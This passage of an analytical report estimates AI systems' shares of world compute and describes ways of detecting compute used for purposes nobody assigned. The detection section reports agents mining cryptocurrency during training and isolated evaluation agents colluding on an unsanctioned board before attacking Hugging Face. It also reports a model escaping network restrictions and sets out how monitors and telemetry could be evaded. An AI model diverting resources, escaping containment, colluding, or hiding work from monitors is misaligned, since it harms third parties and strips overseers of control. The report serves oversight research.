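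Chan and colleagues also describe several limits. More efficient software can reduce the compute needed for the same activity. For example, if agents did 50% more work with half the compute per task, internal inference would fall by 25% even though the company relied on agents more. Market conditions and investors' demands can also change how much compute goes to customers. Companies may define the categories differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. They would also collect the data themselves, and might understate automation to avoid government intervention.

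The proposed categories would need changes to produce an internal share. External deployment includes hidden reasoning, which a company would have to report separately. Monitoring has no category of its own. The metric also covers a whole company, so dividing the result among its systems would still require an attribution rule. Because the metric counts operations, it leaves out idle chips and gives less weight to experiments with low utilisation. Reporting chip-hours alongside FLOP would fix this.

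Chan and colleagues rate the data as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Such totals could show that internal use was growing, but not how much of the compute any one system was using.

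## A worked estimate and what its result would mean

Until developers report figures like these, anyone who wants a number for one system has to fill the gaps with assumptions. The calculation below does this for the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's main model at the end of 2025. ("Main model" means the one that did most of the serving, together with its variants.) Two of the five inputs are pure assumptions:

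| Input | Value | Rough 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Modelled, from disclosed power |
| World's running AI compute | 16 million H100e | 12.8–20 million | Modelled, from chip sales |
| Part of OpenAI's compute that serves users | 1/2 | 41–61% | Modelled, from reported spending |
| Part of that serving done by the main model | 2/3 | 51–87% | Assumed |
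| Part of the main model's serving that is hidden reasoning | 2/3 | 47–94% | Assumed |

$$\frac{1.74}{16} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.024$$

The answer is 2.4%, or about 387,000 H100e. The same assumptions give 1.3% for Anthropic, which had a smaller fleet and spent about 40% of its compute budget on serving users.

No outsider has measured any of the five inputs. Epoch AI published the interval for OpenAI's compute, but the other four are judgements. World compute would be at the top of its range if every chip sold were already running.

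The assumed inputs may well be too high. They imply that the main model had 580,000 H100e for serving users. At 10% utilisation, a model with 100 billion active parameters could use that capacity to write 11 billion answers a day, more than one for every person alive, each as long as OpenAI's sample response. Perhaps the real model was much larger, many requests were long agent tasks, or many chips were idle. But the main model could also have used less than two-thirds of the serving capacity.

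Two-thirds is also towards the upper end of the published examples, in which hidden reasoning makes up 17% to 86% of output tokens. If the share were 30% instead, the estimate would be 1.1%.

### How the errors combine

Because the estimate multiplies and divides its inputs, their errors are easiest to treat as factors. For OpenAI's compute, the top of the interval is 1.75 times the bottom, so the typical factor between the middle and either end is 1.32, the square root of 1.75. The factors for the other inputs, in the order of the table, are 1.25, 1.22, 1.30 and 1.41.

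Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up, and the square root of the sum gives the logarithm of the combined factor *F*:

$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln 1.32)^2 + (\ln 1.25)^2 + (\ln 1.22)^2 + (\ln 1.30)^2 + (\ln 1.41)^2} \approx 0.594$$

So *F* is about 1.81. Dividing and multiplying 2.42% by 1.81 gives a range of 1.3% to 4.4%. If all five errors were in the same direction, the share could be as low as 0.7% or as high as 8.9%, but independent errors would very rarely line up that way.

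Some of these errors probably aren't independent. For instance, if the main model reasoned at greater length than expected, its hidden reasoning and OpenAI's total inference would both be larger. A correlation of 0.5 between those two inputs widens the range only slightly, to 1.3–4.6%.

The two assumptions account for just over half of the variance. If OpenAI published both splits, the range would narrow to 1.6 to 3.6%. A perfect count of the world's running chips would barely narrow the range, leaving it at 1.4 to 4.2%.

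### The same model under other rules

The range covers errors in the inputs but not disagreements about what to count, which can move the answer further:

| Change to the calculation | Result |
|---|---:|
| No change | 2.4% |
| Divide by all chips sold, 20 million H100e | 1.9% |
| Assume a two-quarter installation delay, for OpenAI and for the world | 2.7% |
| Add eight billion phones and PCs at 10 trillion operations per second | 0.7% |
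| Include copies of the model that Microsoft hosts | 3.6% |
| Count visible answers as well as hidden reasoning | 3.6% |
| Also count research and training, in proportion to serving | about 7% |

The row for Microsoft's copies uses Epoch AI's high estimate, which makes OpenAI's total 25% larger. The result rises by 50% because all of the added compute serves users, while only half of OpenAI's own does.

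The last row is the model's total share under proportional division. Counting only direct use would give a share between 3.6% and 7%, depending on how much computing power the model's final training used.

All of these figures leave out the copies that work for OpenAI's own staff, which belong in the internal share. Using the rough 2026 figure of 4% of the company's compute for staff agents would add about 0.4 percentage points. The addition for the end of 2025 is smaller, because OpenAI's staff used agents much less then.

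### What a large or rising share is evidence of

If the 2.4% became 5% a year later, the most likely cause would be higher demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely reason that chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year. More users, longer reasoning and more copies working in parallel all take more chips, and the total doesn't measure them separately.

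A share can also rise because another developer's has fallen. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May, roughly 300,000 H100e, more than 1% of the world's running AI compute, moved from one developer to the other without any change in either company's models. Such transfers are a good reason to track shares for anyone worried about a few companies controlling the supply of AI.

A system's share of computing power is a poor guide to its capability. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding. A developer can use the same chips to run one strong model or many copies of a weak one.

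A large share isn't evidence of intent either. The systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram include large transformers, the same broad design that chatbots use. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Meta's recommendation systems used about 5% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly twice the figure for OpenAI's hidden reasoning. That share doesn't suggest that the systems have plans of their own. People at Meta decided to use the chips that way because the recommendations make money.

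The size of a share also doesn't measure how well people control the system. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026 and that its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 21,000 decisions. The agents would have used about as much compute if the monitor had blocked none. Someone would have to look at the purpose of the work to learn whether any of it was unassigned.

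### How fast the leading shares could grow

Epoch AI's projection starts with Anthropic and OpenAI together at 20% of the world's AI compute, slightly above the 18% that its later estimates imply for the end of 2025. It supposes that their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did through 2025, while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

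The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. It would pass 100% by the middle of the sixth year, so one of the two growth rates has to change before then.

The timing depends heavily on how much faster the two companies' compute grows than the world's. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's more recent figure, the two companies would use all of it in less than three and a half years. If their own growth also slowed to threefold a year, their share would take almost four years to double. OpenAI's plans suggest some slowing. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and 12 GW would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power, down from threefold, though newer chips would provide more computing per watt.

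The two companies also can't simply take the others' compute, because much of it is under long contracts that Epoch AI expects could be very expensive to buy out. If they did reach 80% of the world's compute, and hidden reasoning in their main models still used two-ninths of their share, that reasoning would account for about 18% of the world's total.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI argues that this puts an economic ceiling on the trend. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling the compute would mean roughly tripling what the world spends on it:

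$$\frac{4}{1.3} \approx 3.1$$

Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to pass $9 trillion in 2029, about 9% of the present world economy. Large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, and that spending already takes most of their operating profits. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy itself. It expects progress to continue once spending reaches its limit, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

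### Why a small or steady share can still matter

A system can do far more work without using a larger share:

$$\text{work done} = \text{share} \times \text{world compute} \times \text{work per unit of compute}$$

Suppose the main model's hidden reasoning kept using 2.4% of the world's running compute through 2026. If sales kept their recent pace, that compute would rise from 16 million to about 42 million H100e over the year. If better software also cut the compute needed for each task to a third, the model would do nearly eight times as much work. If its share fell by half, it would still do about four times as much.

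The cut to a third is a made-up figure, and real efficiency gains are very hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also argues that most of the gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and that some new methods help more in large training runs. A big developer may therefore gain more from each additional chip than a small one, which is another reason equal shares needn't produce equal results.

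A small share of the world's computing power can be enough for work with large consequences. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 27 million H100-hours, which the world's AI chips running at the end of 2025 could supply in 1.7 hours, or about 0.02% of a year. The training run still used nearly four times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

Internal agents may be another example. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. If each kept a full H100e busy, together they would have used about 0.1% of the world's running AI compute. If each needed ten times as much, the share would still be only about 1%. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a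 general instruction while a person supervised. An outsider watching only Anthropic's share of world compute would have had little chance of noticing this change.

### What growth in internal use would mean for research

The best outside evidence on whether such work speeds up AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

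METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speedup. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and most of that to AI assisting researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered informal polls quickly and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

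METR saw far more than the public can, including Anthropic's spending on agent inference over time, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An estimate of the internal share needs that kind of record, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

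The role of compute is the main point in dispute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so making them faster helps less if the supply of chips stays the same. A simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expresses this as:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

With compute held fixed, making labour 3.5 times as productive doubles progress, because 3.5 to the power 0.55 is about 2. METR (2026) likewise estimated in July that overall research speed would double if researchers worked around 3.5 times as fast.

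In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets a much larger number, about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better software and more training compute both improve models, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra then treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, which means labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to about ten. Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but every step is uncertain and the staff polls are weak support.

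Both calculations assume that experiment compute grew at its usual rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that this was true at Anthropic. A company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli finds that counting the growth in experiment compute lowers AI's share of the speedup from 80% to less than half. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer if labour and R&D compute grow at the same rate. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

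METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can give more chips to experiments while its training runs grow at the usual rate. Public figures are mixed. Anthropic's cloud spending grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, and its compute costs grew 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, though higher prices explain some of that. Measured in chips, growth appears to be slowing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet grew nearly sixfold during 2025, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e, but the power Anthropic expected to have in 2026 implies growth of only 2.5- to 3.5-fold that year. All of these figures include compute that serves customers.

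The answer matters for Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set a threshold for dramatically faster progress. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be AI automating research rather than growth in compute. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Tadepalli's argument is compatible with the doubling but weakens the case that AI automation caused it.

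It also affects which part of a developer's compute to watch. If Tadepalli is right, much of the growth would be in compute for experiments, while the agents' own inference could stay small, so someone tracking only the internal share would miss that growth. METR found no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would hold Anthropic back over the next year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If a shortage did appear, Anthropic's share of the world's chips would become a much better guide to the speed of its research.

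### The dispute over compute as an indicator

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is useful for policy because it is easier to count than data, algorithms or talent. Large data centres are hard to hide, only a few companies make chips, and governments can deny chips to particular buyers. Sastry and colleagues think governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, direct resources and enforce rules, but they warn that badly designed policies could harm privacy and concentrate power. Tadepalli has recently taken the same approach, favouring regulations that restrict R&D compute.

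In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for training-compute thresholds such as the EU's to work well. Smaller models have often outperformed larger ones, and a developer can improve a finished model's answers by using more compute at inference, which a training threshold doesn't count.

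A share of world compute avoids one of these problems, because the number of chips needed to reach 2%, for example, grows with the world's supply, while 10²⁵ operations get cheaper every year. A share also counts inference, which training thresholds miss. But Hooker's main objection applies even more strongly to shares, because a developer can train a model well above the EU's threshold with about 0.02% of a year's compute. Although a share is good evidence of who could carry out the largest projects, it is therefore poor evidence of who might do something dangerous.

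How a developer divides its compute may be more informative than how much it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, alongside the automation of research and the oversight of agents. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the safety share was about 12%. Neither percentage depends on the size of the world's chip stock, and both give some indication of what the company uses its chips for, which a share of world compute doesn't show.

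Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are sceptical for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. If they are right, OpenAI's share could double years before any comparable change in hospitals or courts. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. This gap weakens METR's result, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges the index could overstate the real improvement.

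Their argument is weakest inside AI companies. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, so at least one organisation has changed very quickly. But Anthropic builds the tool, employs the people who use it and has plenty of computing power, a combination few hospitals or courts have.

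## Detecting compute used for purposes nobody assigned

In December 2025, researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an AI agent had used some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency, which involves running calculations for a currency's network in return for coins. They were building ROME, an openly available model that writes software and does other tasks with tools, and they described the mining in one passage of a long technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025). If their account is right, this compute was unassigned, because nobody had asked for the mining and the agent's tasks didn't require it.

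Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which checks traffic to and from the servers, flagged a burst of rule violations from the team's training machines. Some were attempts to reach other computers on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training results had shown no earlier sign of this, and the team doesn't mention any in the chips' own readings.

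The team first suspected a network configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the system's telemetry and the records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent itself had started the steps that led to it.

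The team reported that the agent diverted compute from training and raised costs, but didn't report how many GPUs it used or for how long. ROME's unassigned share therefore can't be calculated, even roughly.

It is also unclear which model did the mining and why. The passage attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but it appears in a part of the paper about preparing training data, for which the team ran several models, so the agent could have been ROME or one of the others. The team calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training but doesn't explain what it was instrumental for. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that the trigger is unclear and suggests that the training data may have included material about mining. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded when Axios asked for comment for *This AI agent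 freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

Whether this counts as unassigned use depends on what caused the mining. If an employee had used the agent to mine, or an outsider had hidden instructions in a file it read, a person would have supplied the purpose. The team writes that no prompt requested mining, which makes it less likely that someone simply asked the agent to do it. But logs showing that the agent started the mining can't rule out a hidden instruction, and the passage doesn't reproduce any of the logs.

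### The operator's ledger

The ROME team found the mining because it produced unusual network traffic. An operator can search more systematically by accounting for all of its capacity:

$$\text{capacity} = \text{assigned jobs} + \text{planned idle time} + \text{failures} + \text{unexplained remainder}$$

An assigned job has a recorded purpose and a person responsible for it. Planned idle time includes chips in reserve and chips waiting for scheduled work. Failures include broken chips and the time that crashed jobs lose before they restart.

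For a fleet of 1.74 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, the ledger might look like this (the percentages are invented):

| Entry | H100e | Share of the fleet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assigned jobs | 1,531,200 | 88.0% |
| Planned idle time | 121,800 | 7.0% |
| Failures | 85,260 | 4.9% |
| Unexplained remainder | 1,740 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,740,000 | 100% |

The remainder, 1,740 H100e, is about 0.01% of the 16 million H100e then running worldwide. That is far too little to notice in any estimate of OpenAI's share, but it is still a lot of computing power. Renting it for a year at $1.70 per H100e per hour would cost about $26 million. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in five and a half months. At 10% utilisation, they could generate 34 million answers a day with a 100-billion-parameter model, each as long as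 OpenAI's sample response.

Subtracting one large total from another is a poor way to find such a small amount, because an error of 0.5% in the assigned jobs would be 7,656 H100e, more than four times the remainder. The operator should instead give every chip exactly one label for every minute. If a busy chip has no label, someone can then investigate it, knowing where it is and when it was busy.

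Most discrepancies will probably have ordinary explanations, such as a mislabelled job, two clocks that are out of sync, or a crashed job that left a program running. Employees and hackers also steal computing time. The discrepancies that remain unexplained are therefore cases to investigate, and only some of them, perhaps none, will be unassigned use by an AI system.

A remainder of zero doesn't prove that no compute was misused, either. The GPUs in the ROME case belonged to a legitimate training run, so the ledger would have counted the mining under assigned jobs.

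### Where unassigned use could occur

An AI system could do unassigned work outside any job, inside a legitimate job, or inside the model's own calculation. An operator needs different equipment and records to detect each kind.

An agent that has permission to start programs might run one outside any assigned job, on chips that the ledger lists as idle or broken. This is the easiest case to detect, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. To match every busy chip to a job in the ledger, the operator needs a central service that gives each job an identity, software that blocks any program without one, and regular searches for programs that got around the block.

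When compute is diverted inside a legitimate job, the ledger still balances because the chips have a valid label. A budget for each job can help detect this. If a training run is planned to take 100,000 chip-hours and takes 130,000, somebody should find out why. Smaller diversions are harder to notice because the chips in these jobs are often idle some of the time anyway.

*Let It Flow* explains why GPUs have spare time during reinforcement learning for agents. The model first makes many attempts at its tasks, which typically takes about 70% of the total time, and the training software then uses the results to update the model's parameters. Most attempts finish quickly, but a few run long, leaving many GPUs underused while the update waits. Unassigned work in those gaps might not delay the job at all. The team's training software moves GPUs between attempts and updates as demand changes.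 This is meant to speed up training, but it should also leave less idle capacity inside the job.

Suppose a model is answering a question about tax and, in the same calculation, also works on something unrelated. The power draw, chip activity and token bill would be about the same as without the unrelated work, so no meter would detect it. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, whatever the numbers in the calculation represent. Long contexts require more compute, but the increase doesn't reveal the purpose of the work either.

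A single multiplication can contribute to both the tax answer and the unrelated work, so there is no unique way to divide the compute between them, and it is unclear what a meter should measure. The unrelated work also takes no capacity away from anyone, since the chip would have performed the same number of operations without it. If the model wrote extra hidden tokens for the unrelated work, the operator could count them, and a reader might notice the change of subject.

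### Evidence from the chips

AI chips record their own power draw, temperature, memory use and activity. These readings are useful for the ledger only if they are stored with the identity of the job that produced them. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) sets out a way to turn raw readings into a description of each job.

The method compares the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory with the chip's balance point:

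$$\text{balance point} = \frac{\text{peak operations per second}}{\text{peak bytes moved per second}}$$

A chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations and move 3 trillion bytes per second has a balance point of about 333 operations per byte. Arithmetic limits its speed above that point, and memory limits it below. The method labels each reading as limited by arithmetic or by memory, then adds up the labels for the whole job. It also measures how evenly the work is spread across the job's GPUs and over time. An operator looking for unassigned work could use this to find a few chips that behave differently from the rest of their job.

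In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to detect whether a GPU is training a model. It uses nine standard readings from Nvidia GPUs, sampled once a second, none of which reveals the program's code, the model's parameters or the training data. Training shows up in these readings partly because the backward pass uses extra energy.

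Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combined the results of 400 decision trees. It was correct 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else as training. Disguising the work lowers the classifier's accuracy, in the hardest cases by a lot.

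An error rate of 3% is a serious problem in a large fleet where unassigned work is rare. Suppose the operator checks a million chips that should all be running inference, and 1,740 of them are secretly training a model:

| | Chips | Flagged as training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secretly training | 1,740 | 1,721 |
| Running inference as recorded | 998,260 | 30,547 |

Only about one flag in 19 would be correct. Watching each chip for longer may not help much, because the classifier was almost as accurate with 5 seconds of readings as with 30. This suggests many of the errors come from workloads that look like training the whole time they run. The operator can raise the threshold for a flag, which would miss more real cases, or compare the flags with the job records and investigate only those without an innocent explanation.

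Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier only on Nvidia GPUs, with at most eight working together. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and much of Anthropic's and Google's capacity consists of Trainium chips and TPUs. A version trained on data from gaming cards often did worse than guessing when tested on data-centre chips, so an operator would need to train the classifier on examples from its own hardware.

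The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that whoever is hiding the work can't change them. This is reasonable for an agent with an ordinary user's permissions, but not for one that has gained control of the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) points out that current GPUs provide few readings an observer can trust if the machine may have been altered. It proposes measuring how long calculations take and how memory behaves, which gives statistical evidence that a GPU is busy without relying on its built-in counters. Sensors that don't depend on the operator would provide another check.

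Even perfect recognition of the type of work wouldn't reveal its purpose. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) describes a study of the cryptocurrency Pearl, whose miners perform matrix arithmetic on random numbers, the same kind of arithmetic that AI models spend most of their time on. According to the study, the network produced no useful AI computation, and its rules don't check whether the arithmetic comes from real training or inference. A classifier trained to separate older kinds of mining from AI work might do much worse on Pearl. It would also miss an agent that used an inference server to answer questions nobody had asked, because that work is inference.

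### Network logs and agents' actions

Network logs worked well in the ROME case because mining requires communication with outside computers. An operator should record which job opened each connection, so that it can trace an alert without matching timestamps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has kept the clusters that train its frontier models disconnected from the live internet since July 2026, so any outside connection from one of them is suspicious in itself. But a program that keeps its results inside the cluster produces no outside traffic.

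Unassigned activity can also use too little compute to show up in the ledger or the chips' readings. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

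A rough calculation shows how little computing the messages needed. If each message or file averaged 1,000 tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote them all at 10% utilisation, the writing would take about 39 H100-hours:

$$\frac{2 \times 100 \times 10^{9} \times 70{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.10 \times 3{,}600} \approx 39$$

That is about a millionth of what a fleet of 1.74 million H100e can supply in a day. Reading the messages and acting on them must have taken more compute, perhaps far more, but even a thousand times as much would be 0.1% of the fleet's daily capacity.

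Detecting this activity requires reviewing what the agents do. OpenAI uses several layers of automated review, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Small classifiers look for known patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models check the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can examine the full record and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI applies this review to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and to its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex.

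The classifiers check every token the model produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. It expects staff to pause the activity if the alert points to a likely breach of an important security boundary and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

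OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to that incident, and the next incident may look different.

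The internal-activity classifiers are the only tools described here that could detect unassigned work inside the model's calculation. They could show that a suspicious pattern was present at a given token, but not how much compute it used. They can also miss patterns that nobody has trained them to find. Reading the model's reasoning has a related weakness because, as OpenAI notes, a model that leaves out its intention to cheat is harder to monitor than one that writes it down.

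All these methods depend on records that the agent can't change. If the agent in the ROME case had been able to edit its logs, the team might never have connected the traffic to the agent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where no one can alter them. The ledger needs the same protection, since an agent that can relabel a job can hide its work under someone else's budget.

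Monitoring itself uses a good deal of compute, so companies have a reason to apply it selectively. The Next Web pointed out that in August OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it was monitoring. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools. This coverage is much broader, but it still isn't stated as a percentage of compute that could be entered in a ledger.

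### Stopping a job

An operator that finds unassigned work needs a reliable way to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model's output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how stopping a job works. A new job requests an identity from Control Room, and any job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identity to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the GPUs. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the engines use stored permissions instead of making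 a fresh check for each of a huge number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write and change the code for their own experiments, while almost all research inference goes through a few shared programs. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that OpenAI continually searches for engines running without Control Room, whether by mistake or on purpose. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. When OpenAI announced the system, this safeguard covered research on frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to other research within days.

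The job identities may be as valuable for the ledger as the ability to stop jobs, because they let the operator compare the compute used to serve a job's requests with the job's budget. The searches for unregistered engines cover unassigned use outside any job.

However, the 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives the order to halt, so they don't include the time OpenAI would take to detect a problem. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced the system, a model in training reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its network access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A job using 1,740 H100e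 would consume about 17 H100e-hours in 35 seconds, but 4,350 in two and a half hours.

Control Room also stops model output but not every program an agent may have started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A mining program needs no model output once it has started, so it could presumably continue on the same chips. To stop it, the operator would also have to end the job's other programs and take back its chips.

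The system covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. The servers that run models for customers have separate shutdown procedures, and the company hasn't said how long those take. According to CIOL, OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many interventions followed false alerts. The 35-second figure is therefore a measure of how quickly one mechanism works after an order, and it doesn't indicate how much unassigned use there has been.

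### What an unassigned share would mean

An operator has to separate unassigned use from unauthorised use before it can report a percentage. The model that reached an outside chatbot in September broke the rules, but it was trying to answer a research question that a person had set, so that compute does not count as unassigned. An operator could therefore report an unassigned share of zero even when there had been serious misconduct.

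The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. OpenAI had assigned the agents a cybersecurity evaluation, and some of their messages may have been attempts to do well in it. Whether the compute used for those messages counts as unassigned depends on how broadly the task is defined. A workable rule is to count work as assigned if it serves a goal that a person set, even if the method was forbidden, and to report forbidden methods separately. The operator would then have to sort the messages by what the agents were trying to achieve, which may not be clear from their logs.

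A large unassigned share could also be less dangerous than a small one. Because of a programming error, an agent might leave a pointless test that nobody asked for running on 10,000 chips over a weekend. All of that compute would be unassigned, but the harm would mostly be a large bill. The messages between the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably took a tiny fraction of that compute. An operator should therefore report what the unassigned work did as well as how much compute it used.

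No operator can review all the work of a large fleet in detail, but it can estimate an upper limit from a random sample. Suppose investigators pick *n* chip-hours at random, trace each to its purpose and find no unassigned work. If the true unassigned fraction is *p*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest fraction that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

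$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean samples, the operator could be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of its compute, or 1,740 H100e in the example fleet, was unassigned. Reducing the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean samples. These limits assume that investigators recognise unassigned work whenever they see it. If they miss half of it, each limit doubles. The sample also can't put a limit on unrelated work inside the model's own calculation, because investigators can't tell how much of a chip-hour went to it.

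## Why outsiders cannot easily check the figure

Only the operator has the job records needed to trace a chip-hour to its purpose. Several other companies each have some relevant information, but none has all the data needed to calculate the system's share of world compute.

### Who knows what

Cloud companies know the most about how much capacity a developer has. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how these companies could support AI regulation, reports that they record the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use for billing. To keep the service running, they also collect each cluster's power draw and the traffic between its machines, and some record how busy each chip is. They normally can't inspect a customer's code, data or training settings, because they design their services to prevent it.

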